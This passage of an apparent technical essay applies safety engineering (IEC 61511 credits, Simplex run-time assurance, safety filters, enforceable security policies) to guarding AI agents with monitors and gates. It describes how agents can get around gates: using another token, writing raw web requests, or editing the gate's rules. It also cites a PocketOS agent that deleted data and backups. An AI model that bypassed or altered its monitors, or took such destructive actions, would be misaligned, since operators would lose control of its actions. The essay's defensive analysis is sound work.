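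Designers can also claim decomposition too easily. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose a driving model with separate branches for cameras, laser scanners and other inputs, and compare these branches to independent subsystems under ISO 26262. If a camera fails, the other branches may still supply enough information. But all the branches feed one shared internal representation, and one network combines them, so an error in that network would affect every branch. In the implementation the paper sketches, software even projects the laser data onto the camera's image before a single network reads both. The proposal is conceptual and leaves verifying the independence of the branches to future work.

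### Process plants: a credit of at most 10

IEC 61511 applies to safety systems in process industries such as oil refining and chemicals. A plant has an ordinary control system that keeps temperatures and pressures near their targets, and usually a separate safety system that shuts equipment down in an emergency. The ordinary system can also prevent some accidents, but engineers build it to a lower standard. Ed Marszal explains in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* that IEC 61511 therefore caps the risk reduction engineers may claim for it at a factor of 10. To claim more, they must design and manage it as a safety system.

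Suppose an outside fault, such as a loss of cooling water, starts a dangerous sequence once a year, and the plant's target is one accident in 10,000 years. The protections must together reduce the risk by a factor of

$$\frac{1 \text{ per year}}{1/10{,}000 \text{ per year}} = 10{,}000.$$

If the ordinary controller would independently stop the sequence, it can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10, and the safety system must supply the remaining factor of 1,000. Without that credit, the safety system must supply the full 10,000. For safety functions that act on demand, SIL 3 covers reductions from 1,000 to 10,000, and Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers* says engineers are reluctant to build even to that level. The 2016 edition of the standard also singles out cases that need a reduction of 10,000 or more.

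AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, allows credit for an ordinary control system as protection against a hazard only if the system is not associated with the event that starts the sequence leading to that hazard. Another part of the control system may still receive credit if it is independent of the part that failed.

The standard also limits how reliable an engineer may assume the ordinary controller to be. In another episode of Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, Marszal discusses a minimum of $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years, when the controller's failure starts the sequence. This minimum applies however good the controller's record is. The table applies both limits to the same target.

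| What starts the hazard | Assumed rate | Credit for the controller | Reduction the safety system must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside fault that the controller can independently stop | Once a year | 10 | 1,000 |
| An outside fault that also disables the controller | Once a year | None | 10,000 |
| The controller | Once a year | None | 10,000 |
| The controller, at the lowest rate allowed | About once in 11 years | None | About 880 |

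The reasoning in IEC 61511 also applies to agents, although the standard does not govern companies that host databases. If an agent sends a destructive command about once a year, an instruction to double-check before deleting anything does not count as a separate layer of protection. The instruction may make bad commands rarer, but the agent's measured failure rate would then include that improvement. An operator also should not assume a rate of one bad command in 1,000 years because a few months of use went well.

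An agent could earn credit against a hazard that something else starts, for example by moving files before a full disk stops a database. A credit of 10 would require it to fail on no more than one in ten such occasions. IEC (2003), in guidance on an earlier edition, applies the same ceiling of 10 to people who respond to alarms, unless the whole alarm and response meets the safety standard. Even credit within that ceiling depends on a written response, enough time to act and a trained operator. Whoever runs an agent would need comparable evidence, including tests in which a disk fills up.

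### What two components can share

All these rules depend on the parts being independent, which a diagram with two boxes does not establish. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, a 2025 report by the Brazilian, European, American and Canadian aviation authorities, deals with development errors that affect several supposedly independent components. For example, writing two programs separately and building them with different compilers protects against a compiler error, but not against an error in their shared specification. Similarly, if two gates implement the rule "staging volumes are disposable", both will approve deleting a staging volume that holds the only copy of something important.

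Shared sensors are the most familiar problem. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) gives the example of two neural networks that share a camera, where a corrupted image may defeat both. IEC's guidance likewise rules out credit for an alarm that uses either the safety system's sensor or a control sensor whose failure could create the emergency. For a gate, the equivalent of a sensor is the records it consults. If the gate relies only on the agent's request to determine that a volume belongs to staging, one misunderstanding defeats both the agent and the gate. The gate should check with the hosting service instead.

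Fenn and colleagues discuss the objection that an aircraft's main system will usually perceive the world better than a monitor with its own, cheaper sensors. This is less of a problem for a storage gate, because it can query the same authoritative record as the agent without going through the agent.

Shared credentials are probably the easiest failure to overlook in software. PocketOS's backups protected it against a corrupted table, but not against a token that could delete both the data and the backups. An agent can likewise bypass a gate if it can find another token and call the hosting service directly.

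A monitor built on the agent's own model may share its blind spots. The aviation authorities consider it crucial that the error a monitor should catch cannot affect the monitor or its response. Using a different model helps somewhat, but two models may have learned from much of the same text, and a malicious web page could mislead both if both read it. Running a second copy of the same model helps even less. Marszal similarly says that in control systems a hot standby, a spare controller ready to take over, is not redundancy.

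The agent may be able to edit the gate that monitors it. A coding agent with write access to the repository that holds the gate's rules could weaken them while fixing an unrelated error, without intending to evade them. Safety engineers call this a cascading failure because one component's failure causes the other's. The remedy is to store the rules and the credential for changing them where the agent cannot access them.

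Human supervision does not reliably make up for missing independence. The aviation authorities give crew intervention little weight against development errors, because a crew has to notice the problem and correct it in time. A person supervising an agent may also have too little time, since a destructive action can finish in seconds, as the nine-second PocketOS deletion did.

### Three layers of probabilistic contracts

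*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to combine guarantees for language model agents. It argues that no single check can establish safety, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Its example is a care-home robot that a caregiver tells to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing residents during rest periods.

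The user layer checks the plan against the instruction and the home's policies, and rejects a visit during rest hours. The operational layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the current conditions. It blocks a visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, the functional layer limits its force and stops it if a resident comes too close. Each layer has a contract to deliver a stated guarantee, with some probability, if a stated assumption holds. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

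Let $p_U$ be the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, $p_{O|U}$ the probability that the operational guarantee holds given that the user guarantee does, and $p_{F|OU}$ the probability that the functional guarantee holds given both. The chain rule of probability gives

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O|U} \times p_{F|OU}.$$

With the paper's illustrative values, this is $0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 = 0.857$, so about one run in seven would break at least one guarantee. The formula does not assume independence, so it still applies if the user layer removes plans that would have caused problems later.

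An agent and its gate allow harm only if both fail, so their failure probabilities multiply. In the care home, safety requires all three guarantees to hold, so this product multiplies success probabilities instead, and a strong layer cannot make up for a weak one. Shared causes of failure also have opposite effects in the two cases. Two guards against the same hazard protect least when they always fail together. But if two required guarantees each hold 90% of the time, both hold in 90% of runs when they always fail together, compared with 81% when their failures are independent.

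The chain rule is correct, but Bensalem and colleagues misdescribe another formula, which uses the rates at which pairs of layers fail together. It gives an upper bound on safety, not the lower bound they claim, because it omits the correction for runs in which all three layers fail. In their example, the formula gives 0.830, while the exact calculation from the same inputs gives 0.826. The exact result should also equal the chain rule's 0.857, so the illustrative numbers can't all describe one system.

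The argument for checking at several times is persuasive, but the claim that there must be at least three layers is weaker. Bensalem and colleagues say that a single component able to do the whole job would contain the three stages implicitly, which makes a counterexample hard to imagine. The user layer must also approve the plan before anyone observes the world, whereas a coding agent often forms its plan in response to what it finds. The PocketOS agent, for example, had no reason to delete anything until it encountered the credential mismatch.

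An operator could estimate the conditional probabilities by running the agent on many representative tasks and judging afterwards whether each guarantee held. The share of all runs in which the user guarantee held estimates $p_U$. Among those runs, the share in which the operational guarantee also held estimates $p_{O|U}$, and so on. The operator must not rely only on each layer's output to judge whether its guarantee held, since a layer can approve a bad plan.

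Bensalem and colleagues see three obstacles to turning such counts into reliable bounds. Steps within a run depend on earlier steps, so 200 steps are not 200 independent trials. Uncertainty grows as the estimates are combined. For example, if $p_{O|U}$ is 0.90 rather than 0.94, the result drops from 0.857 to 0.821. Layers that use the same model can also fail together in ways that are hard to measure. Bensalem and colleagues list statistical methods that address parts of the problem, but none that handles all of it. If the model changes, the operator has to estimate the probabilities again.

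Estimating $P(F_G \mid F_A)$, the important number for a gate, requires examples in which the agent has already proposed something harmful. Ordinary use supplies few of these. Testers can write harmful proposals, but the agent's real mistakes may look different. A deterministic gate with a missing rule will miss the same command every time, so its miss rate depends entirely on which commands arrive. An attacker, or an agent that keeps rephrasing a blocked request, can change the mix of commands. The aviation authorities avoid this kind of estimate for development errors, which they want engineers to include in a safety analysis without numerical probabilities.

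### Outputs that somebody can fully verify

An operator may not need to know how often an agent is wrong if something else checks everything it produces. EASA applies this idea to AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. If somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. The principle covers tools rather than components that fly on the aircraft, and EASA says "may", so it does not exempt guarded agents in general.

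When an agent drafts a maintenance roster, conventional code could check that every job has a licensed engineer and that everyone gets the required rest. If safety depends only on those properties, a poor agent wastes time but does not make the roster unsafe. The check has to use the organisation's own licence records, because a list from the agent would not be independent.

Deleting a storage volume is harder to verify. Code can establish that the volume belongs to staging and that a recent backup restores correctly, but it usually cannot establish that nobody needs the data, so the operator relies on the agent's judgement for that. It may help to let the agent only move volumes to an archive that keeps them for 90 days. The code then needs to verify that the archive holds a complete copy and that no running service uses the volume. Anyone who misses the data has 90 days to ask for it back.

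## The Simplex architecture: a verified controller that takes over

The 90-day archive makes a wrong deletion tolerable because somebody can still reverse it. Control engineers use a similar idea when they let software they cannot verify operate a machine. In the Simplex architecture, an unverified "advanced" controller runs the machine, with a simple, verified baseline controller as backup. A verified decision module checks whether the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe after each command, and gives it control if it could not.

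### Why Sha wanted a simple core

The computer scientist Lui Sha (2001) made the case for this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Many engineers believed that building a program in several different ways made it more robust, and Sha questioned this with a small model of reliability. Foo, in slides also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, goes through the model. If $C$ is a program's complexity and $E$ the effort spent on it, then with the other constants set to 1 the program works with probability

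$$R = e^{-C/E}.$$

Suppose the program has complexity $C = 1$ and the budget is $E = 10$. One team that spends the whole budget on a single program achieves a reliability of 0.905. If three teams split the budget equally, each program's reliability is only 0.741, and a majority vote is right with probability 0.833, even if the programs fail independently. A better plan is to spend half the budget on the complex program and half on a backup that is a tenth as complex. If a test catches every failure of the complex program, and the two programs fail independently, at least one works with probability 0.996. If the backup were as complex as the main program, that probability would fall to 0.967, and failures would be about nine times as frequent.

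According to Foo, Sha considered perfect tests and independent failures hard to achieve in practice, so the exact numbers mean little. But the model explains why he cared more about having one simple, reliable core than about having different versions.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast sorter does, and Sha notes that the fast sorter could be a person.

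Sorting is unusually easy to guard because a program can check the answer quickly. Steering commands often can't be checked this way, so Sha used a weaker test for machines, which is whether the baseline controller could still stabilize the machine after the command. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows all others, even if nobody can tell whether they are correct.

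The Boeing 777 has a similar design. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilize it.

### One cycle of the architecture

Control engineers call the machine under control the plant. Let $s$ be its current state, $f(s,a)$ the state it reaches one time step after action $a$, and $\beta(s)$ the action that the baseline controller would take. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, such as collisions. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable set $\mathcal{R}$ as the largest set of states for which

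$$s \in \mathcal{R} \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in \mathcal{R}, \qquad \mathcal{R} \cap U = \varnothing.$$

In other words, no recoverable state is unsafe, and the baseline controller always leads from one recoverable state to another. Each cycle then runs as follows:

1. The advanced controller reads the state $s$ and proposes an action $a$.
2. The decision module predicts the next state, $f(s,a)$.
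3. If the predicted state is in $\mathcal{R}$, the plant executes $a$. If not, the baseline controller takes over and the plant executes $\beta(s)$.

If the plant starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one. At each step, the decision module accepts an action only if the action would lead to a recoverable state. If the module rejects the action, the baseline controller acts instead and keeps the plant in a recoverable state, by the definition of $\mathcal{R}$.

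This argument requires no assumptions about the advanced controller, so only the other two parts need verification. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers also don't have to repeat the verification when the advanced controller changes. This would be a considerable advantage with a hosted language model, which the supplier may replace several times a year. But Hobbs and colleagues think engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller, even when a safety mechanism guards it.

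The argument assumes that the computer system meets three conditions that Sha lists: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the verified parts, the verified parts run on time, and the baseline controller works despite every fault the engineers planned for. An agent violates these conditions if it uses up the decision module's memory or edits the module's code.

The decision module must also switch to the verified controller before the plant reaches the edge of an unsafe state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it still satisfies a rule against collisions, but no driver could stop it in time.

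### A braking example

A car's recoverable set is easy to calculate. Suppose a car is moving at speed $v$ towards a fixed obstacle, its advanced controller can accelerate at up to $a$, and its baseline controller brakes at $b$. The decision module runs every $T$ seconds. In the worst case, the car accelerates as hard as it can until the next check and only then starts to brake. The baseline controller should therefore take over when

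$$vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

exceeds the distance left. The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the higher speed. With $v = 20$ m/s, $a = 3$ m/s² and $b = 8$ m/s², the car needs the following distances.

| Time between checks | Travel before the next check | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.0 m | 25.8 m | 27.8 m |
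| 0.5 s | 10.4 m | 28.9 m | 39.3 m |
| 1 s | 21.5 m | 33.1 m | 54.6 m |
| 2 s | 46.0 m | 42.3 m | 88.3 m |

If the car braked immediately, it would need 25 m to stop. A check every 0.1 seconds adds less than 3 m to that distance, while a check every 2 seconds adds more than 63 m.

The safety margin depends on how often the decision module runs, not on how quickly the advanced controller produces commands. Suppose a language model takes 2 seconds to choose each new acceleration. If the decision module runs only when the model produces an answer, the car needs a margin of 88.3 m. If the module runs every 0.1 seconds and keeps testing the last command while the model works on the next, the car needs 27.8 m. Slowness alone therefore does not make the car unsafe, though the model may still drive badly and the baseline controller may have to take over often.

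A fast monitor helps only if the rest of the safety path is also fast. If the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to respond, the car travels 2 m farther and the shortest distance in the table rises to about 30.6 m. The monitor must also be able to intervene while the action is under way. A hosting service may carry out a deletion as soon as it receives the request, so the monitor has to test that kind of action before the request is sent.

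### When the prediction is wrong

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the prediction $f(s,a)$. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve 4 m/s² rather than 8, the car needs 53.5 m to stop at the shortest checking interval. A decision module that still assumes 8 will wait until the obstacle is 27.8 m away, and in the worst case the car will hit it at about 14 m/s.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on a small delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The researchers reversed the advanced controller's steering and ran the decision module every 0.05 seconds. In simulations that used the same equations as the safety analysis, predicting one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.982 m of its path across four sets of 1,000 runs.

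When the physical robot drove in circles with the same one-step prediction, its largest deviation was between 5.4 and 11.4 m, depending on the setup. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Predicting ten steps (half a second) ahead left three violations, the largest a deviation of 1.11 m. With fifteen steps, the robot stayed within 0.7 m in every setup.

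The researchers then had a neural network, trained on recordings of a person driving, steer the robot along an urban test track with the twelve-step setting. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, apart from the start and end of the track, which they left out of the analysis. The baseline controller took over about once per run, for roughly a second. These results are encouraging, but three runs are few, and only the fifteen-step setting had passed all the circular tests. The proof applied to a simplified robot, and the researchers found the margin that kept the real one safe by trial and error. Jäger and colleagues hope to include wheel slip and motor delay in the analysis so that they can derive the margin from a proof too.

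The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50 available in each cycle. The researchers had done most of the computation beforehand, when they calculated which states were recoverable.

Engineers can also underestimate the recoverable set. This error is safe, but it makes the baseline controller take over too early, so the advanced controller is used less than it could be. Jäger and colleagues reduced this loss by using two baseline controllers. The slower one could recover from a wider range of states, and the faster one took over once the robot was heading back to its path. In simulation, the advanced controller stayed in control until the deviation reached an average of 0.44 m with both baseline controllers, compared with 0.41 m with the slower one alone. This modest gain did not reduce safety in those simulations. *A Barrier Certificate-based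 Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that in a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, the baseline controller took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable. The system also kept its specified safety properties in experiments where an attacker tampered with the neural controller's inputs.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking the fallback while it runs

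Proving in advance that a baseline controller works from every recoverable state can be difficult, especially for a group of vehicles. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. The decision module still needs to be verified, but neither controller does.

The advanced controller proposes a command, and the baseline controller adds a plan for what to do afterwards. A car's plan might be to pull over and stop. The decision module simulates the command and the plan together. If they keep the system safe indefinitely, the module stores the plan and executes the command. If they don't, or if the simulation takes too long, the module discards them and follows the last plan that passed. The system therefore always has a tested plan to fall back on, provided it started with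 one and the simulation is accurate.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 fighters that started in a circle and flew towards its centre. The baseline controller used neural networks that approximate a collision avoidance system for pairs of aircraft, so controlling three or more was outside its intended use. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, where under 500 feet is usually considered a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex was less intrusive. It let the aircraft come within 1,600 feet of each other and so fly straighter paths, while the networks alone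 kept them 5,342 feet apart.

However, a decision module that rejected every new plan would satisfy the safety theorem and still be useless. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues found something close to this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, when simulated robots had to cross a circle without colliding. In the original design, all the robots switch to the stored plan together. With 11 robots, 42% reached their destinations, compared with 8% with 12 robots and none with 13 or more. The stored plan sent every robot outwards, the advanced controller then turned them back towards the centre, and the cycle repeated. The earlier paper had shown a run in which all 12 robots arrived, so that run was probably not typical.

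By switching only as many robots as necessary, Sheikhi and colleagues raised the share that arrived to 99% with 12 robots, 94% with 13 and 59% with 16. The module may have to repeat its simulation several times to find a safe combination, but it can fall back on the full stored plan if time runs out.

### Neural Simplex: handing control back

In Sha's original design, the advanced controller stays off after a takeover until somebody turns it back on. Neural Simplex returns control to it automatically. Phan and colleagues tested Neural Simplex on a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The baseline controller brakes and then picks a safe direction. The rover needs 0.2 m to stop at full speed, and the engineers added 0.2 m as a safety distance and 0.01 m to allow for gaps between the sensors. At that speed, the baseline controller therefore takes over if the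 next step would leave the rover less than 0.41 m from an obstacle. The advanced controller resumes only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. This higher threshold prevents control from switching back and forth repeatedly.

While the baseline controller drives, Neural Simplex also retrains the neural network that made the bad proposal. The network continues to propose actions, but they go only to a simulator, and the training penalizes any that would take the system out of the recoverable set. The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the network from 1,000 starting points without any protection. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 of these runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 and reached the target in 970.

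The result was more striking in a simulation of an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The controller was deliberately undertrained, and the baseline controller had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the remaining 9,600.

A separate experiment with an inverted pendulum suggests that a controller can perform well behind a guard without learning to act safely on its own, depending on how it learns from rejections. Without the guard, networks trained only on the safe actions that replaced their mistakes proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own mistakes proposed none.

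A company that rents a language model usually can't retrain it between actions, but it can still copy the rule for returning control. Phan and colleagues' stricter version of the rule simulates the advanced controller for several steps and returns control only if the simulation shows no new takeover. This is difficult with a language model agent because its next steps depend on text it has not yet read. A simpler rule might require the operator to change something, such as the agent's instructions, before the agent regains control. Otherwise the agent may propose the same action when it returns to the same situation, and the two controllers could get stuck in an endless loop, as the robots did.

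### Safety filters: changing a command slightly

A Simplex system replaces a bad command completely. A safety filter looks for the safe command closest to the one the advanced controller proposed:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a'} \lVert a' - a \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(s,a') \in \mathcal{S},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is a set of states in which some available action can always keep the plant safe.

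Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 27.5 m left, and the system checks it every 0.1 seconds. Its advanced controller proposes accelerating at 3 m/s². Doing that until the next check and then braking fully would take 27.8 m. A Simplex system would instead brake at 8 m/s². A filter would reduce the acceleration to about 1.95 m/s², the highest value that leaves enough room to stop. But at the next check the car would be at the edge of the safe set, and only full braking would pass. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that make smoother changes than this simple one.

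Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex over filters for their robot partly because a filter has to solve an optimization problem in every cycle. For many nonlinear machines, engineers can't easily guarantee that the solver will finish in time. The problem may also have no solution if several constraints conflict. Small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can also switch a constraint on and off rapidly, which makes the controls chatter and wears out the machinery.

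Filters suit numerical actions but are much less suitable for commands in words. A filter on a purchasing agent could reduce an order of 140 units to a limit of 100, although the smaller order may also be wrong. There is no obvious measure of distance between "delete this volume" and "archive this volume", and the permitted command with the closest spelling could delete a different volume.

### Ground collision avoidance and ASTM F3269

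The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. The pilot acts as the "advanced controller", and Auto GCAS takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, told him by radio three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

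One rescue does not give a success rate, but it is good evidence that a deterministic recovery can work when the main controller contributes nothing and a human supervisor can only shout. The task also suits the design because engineers know how an F-16 flies, the aircraft measures its own motion, and one manoeuvre is the right response to most impending crashes into the ground. However, a system that pulled up during normal low flying would itself be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues say that a good design avoids nuisance interventions, and that designers must consider the ability to switch the system off.

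ASTM International, a standards body, published this pattern as standard practice F3269 in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. The standard describes an architecture in which a safety monitor watches a complex function and a switch transfers control to a recovery function. The developer must assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, but not the complex function, to the level the hazard requires. This gives applicants and authorities a common design to discuss, but the applicant still has to show that the monitor acts early enough and the recovery works on the particular aircraft.

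### What carries over to software agents

Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, argued that Simplex applies well beyond control engineering, as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. Some jobs for language model agents do fit. Suppose an agent manages disk space for a database that writes at most 2 GB a minute. The baseline controller is a script that attaches extra storage, which takes 5 minutes. If the decision module checks every minute, the script has to start when free space falls to

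$$2 \times (1 + 5) = 12 \text{ GB}.$$

With a check every 10 minutes, the threshold would be 30 GB. The module would also reject any file copy that left less than that much space free. The database would keep running even if the agent were slow or chose the wrong files to move.

This works because somebody can predict how fast the disk fills, a program can measure its free space, and adding storage is safe. Many other jobs lack at least one of these conditions.

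The first is a known model of the plant. If a faulty program writes 10 GB a minute instead of 2, the 12 GB lasts 72 seconds. This is the same problem as the robot's wheel slip, and it could be worse in software because the limit on writing speed may only describe how the current programs usually behave. Other tasks have hardly any model. For example, no equation predicts how a change to a billing program will affect customers' invoices. Foo mentions that engineers often lack a precise model of a chemical process, so they may have to map its recoverable states by experiment. A company could similarly practise restoring its database from backups, and treat as recoverable only those states from which a restore has worked.

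The decision module must also be able to observe the system's state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can observe the full state, and note that reconstructing missing parts from past observations is error-prone. For a storage volume, the missing information is usually whether anyone still needs the data.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose a partial remedy in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), a research agenda on foundation models in vehicles and robots. They want these models, the large general-purpose ones behind today's agents, to help turn camera images and other data into an explicit description of objects and their relations, which conventional software can check. A component that cannot interpret its input should report "unknown" instead of guessing. A decision module could then treat an unknown state as unrecoverable,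 which is safe but may lead to frequent takeovers.

Zheng and colleagues also propose a Simplex layer for operation, with a learned controller, a monitor and a verified safe controller. They want foundation models in physical systems, but even with this layer, the models only assist with perception and planning and "do not directly control" the machine. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the design, and it lists the accuracy of the explicit description among the unsolved problems.

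The last requirement is a baseline action that stays safe, and for agents this is often the hardest to meet. Stopping the agent is safe for some jobs, but people tend to assume it is always an option, which is badly wrong for others.

| Task | Simple fallback | Does the fallback stay safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a rover among fixed obstacles | Brake to a stop | Yes, if braking starts in time |
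| Flying a fixed-wing aircraft | Fly in a circle | Yes, while fuel lasts and the airspace is clear; stopping is impossible |
| Giving insulin | Turn off the pump | Only in part; it cannot remove insulin already given |
| Editing code in a separate copy | Stop | Yes; the unfinished edits affect nobody until someone adopts them |
| Converting a live database to a new format | Stop halfway | Often not; programs may fail on a mixture of formats |
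| Replacing an access key | Stop after cancelling the old key | No; services lose access until they have the new one |
| Adding servers during a surge in traffic | Stop adding them | No; a fixed rule that adds servers as load rises would be safer |

For the insulin pump, Phan and colleagues count a state as recoverable if turning off the pump will prevent dangerously low blood sugar. Their test does not cover the dangerously high blood sugar that a patient will develop after long enough without insulin. A fallback may therefore prevent one hazard while creating another, so the designer has to decide how long it can stay in control.

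For a database conversion, the baseline controller could be a tested script that restores the old format. It would need enough disk space for both versions, and the decision module would have to reject any step that used up that space or erased the old records. Once new orders arrive only in the new format, running the script would lose them, so the state is no longer fully recoverable. An engineer could delay that point by writing every order in both formats for a week.

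Whether a controller can recover from a bad command depends on the plant, as Railway's 48-hour deletion delay shows. Without the delay, PocketOS had no reliable way to undo a deletion, so every state after the command was unrecoverable. A simple program could use the delay to list pending deletions every hour and cancel any that involve a production volume and lack a person's approval. The data would then survive a wrong command from the agent, as long as the agent's token could not also stop that program. Where no such delay exists, the decision module cannot reverse the deletion afterward, so the best it can do is refuse the call, as a gate does.

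## What a gate in front of tool calls can enforce

Even a fully verified gate cannot enforce every rule its owner might write. Whether it can enforce a rule depends on the rule's form and on which facts the gate can observe when it decides.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program's steps and stopping the program just before a violation. Firewalls and file permissions work this way. The limit exists because such a monitor has a record of what the program has done and is about to do, but no information about what it will do later.

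The term is narrower than the everyday word "safety". A rule is a safety property if every violation shows in a finite history, after which no later step can repair it. Let $P$ be the set of histories that obey the rule, and let $x_{\le n}$ be the first $n$ steps of a history $x$, which may be endless. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\; \forall y:\; x_{\le n}\,y \notin P,$$

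where $y$ is any continuation.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file puts the monitor in the "file read" state, where it stops any attempt to send.

A rule that a seller must eventually provide a service after payment is not a safety property. The seller could always deliver later, so no finite history proves a violation. A monitor can block every other action the seller tries to take after payment, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

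A different problem keeps a gate from directly enforcing rules about information flow. A message leaks a secret if a different secret would have led to a different message, but the monitor observes only one run. Engineers get around this by enforcing a stricter rule that implies the one they want, though the strictest such rule forbids everything. For example, blocking all messages after a program reads a file prevents it from sending what it read, but also blocks harmless messages.

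Two monitors that each enforce a safety property together enforce both, so a team can build a gate from a list of short rules. But each rule works only if the monitor observes every relevant step and the program cannot tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep", and a rule about sending messages has to cover all of them. A gate on a tool called "delete volume" would not have saved PocketOS's data, because the agent wrote its own web request.

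### Deadlines

If the rule about paid services requires the seller to deliver within three days, it is a safety property, because a violation can be seen as soon as the three days are over. Schneider noticed that a monitor still cannot enforce this kind of rule, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor stops the program.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can prevent the login, but it cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow every request within three time units, because the passage of time breaks that rule and the monitor cannot prevent time from passing.

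A gate can't make an agent notify a customer within 24 hours of a refund. A scheduled script could send the notice, but the script would then hold the privilege to send it.

### Holding actions back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can stop a program, suppress its individual actions, or insert actions of their own. For example, when a program makes a series of changes to a database, an edit automaton can hold back each change while reporting to the program that it has happened. It carries out all the changes once the series is complete and legal.

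*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that, by holding back a program's actions, a monitor can enforce practically every safety property. It can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as a rule that any program that acts must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back all other actions until the audit happens, so none of them take effect if the program never performs it.

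The technique works only if there are points at which the whole sequence of actions so far is acceptable. A program that always opens a new resource before closing the last one never reaches such a point, even if it eventually closes each one, so the monitor could never safely release any of its actions.

The technique works only for actions that can wait. Ligatti and colleagues give email as an example of one that can't. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message and wait for the reply before deciding whether to release the message, because the recipient can't reply until it arrives. Payments can have the same problem. If a confirmation must include the bank's reference number, the confirmation can't be written until the bank has moved the money.

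Holding actions back until a monitor can judge them is even harder with agents. Ligatti and Reddy point out that edit automata assume a program never needs the result of an action, so the model excludes even a program that reads a line of text and prints it. In *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, Reddy (2009) analysed monitors for programs in which every action must return a result before the program continues. A language model agent usually works like this. If an agent needs nine query results to write its tenth query, a monitor cannot hold back the first nine until it sees the tenth.

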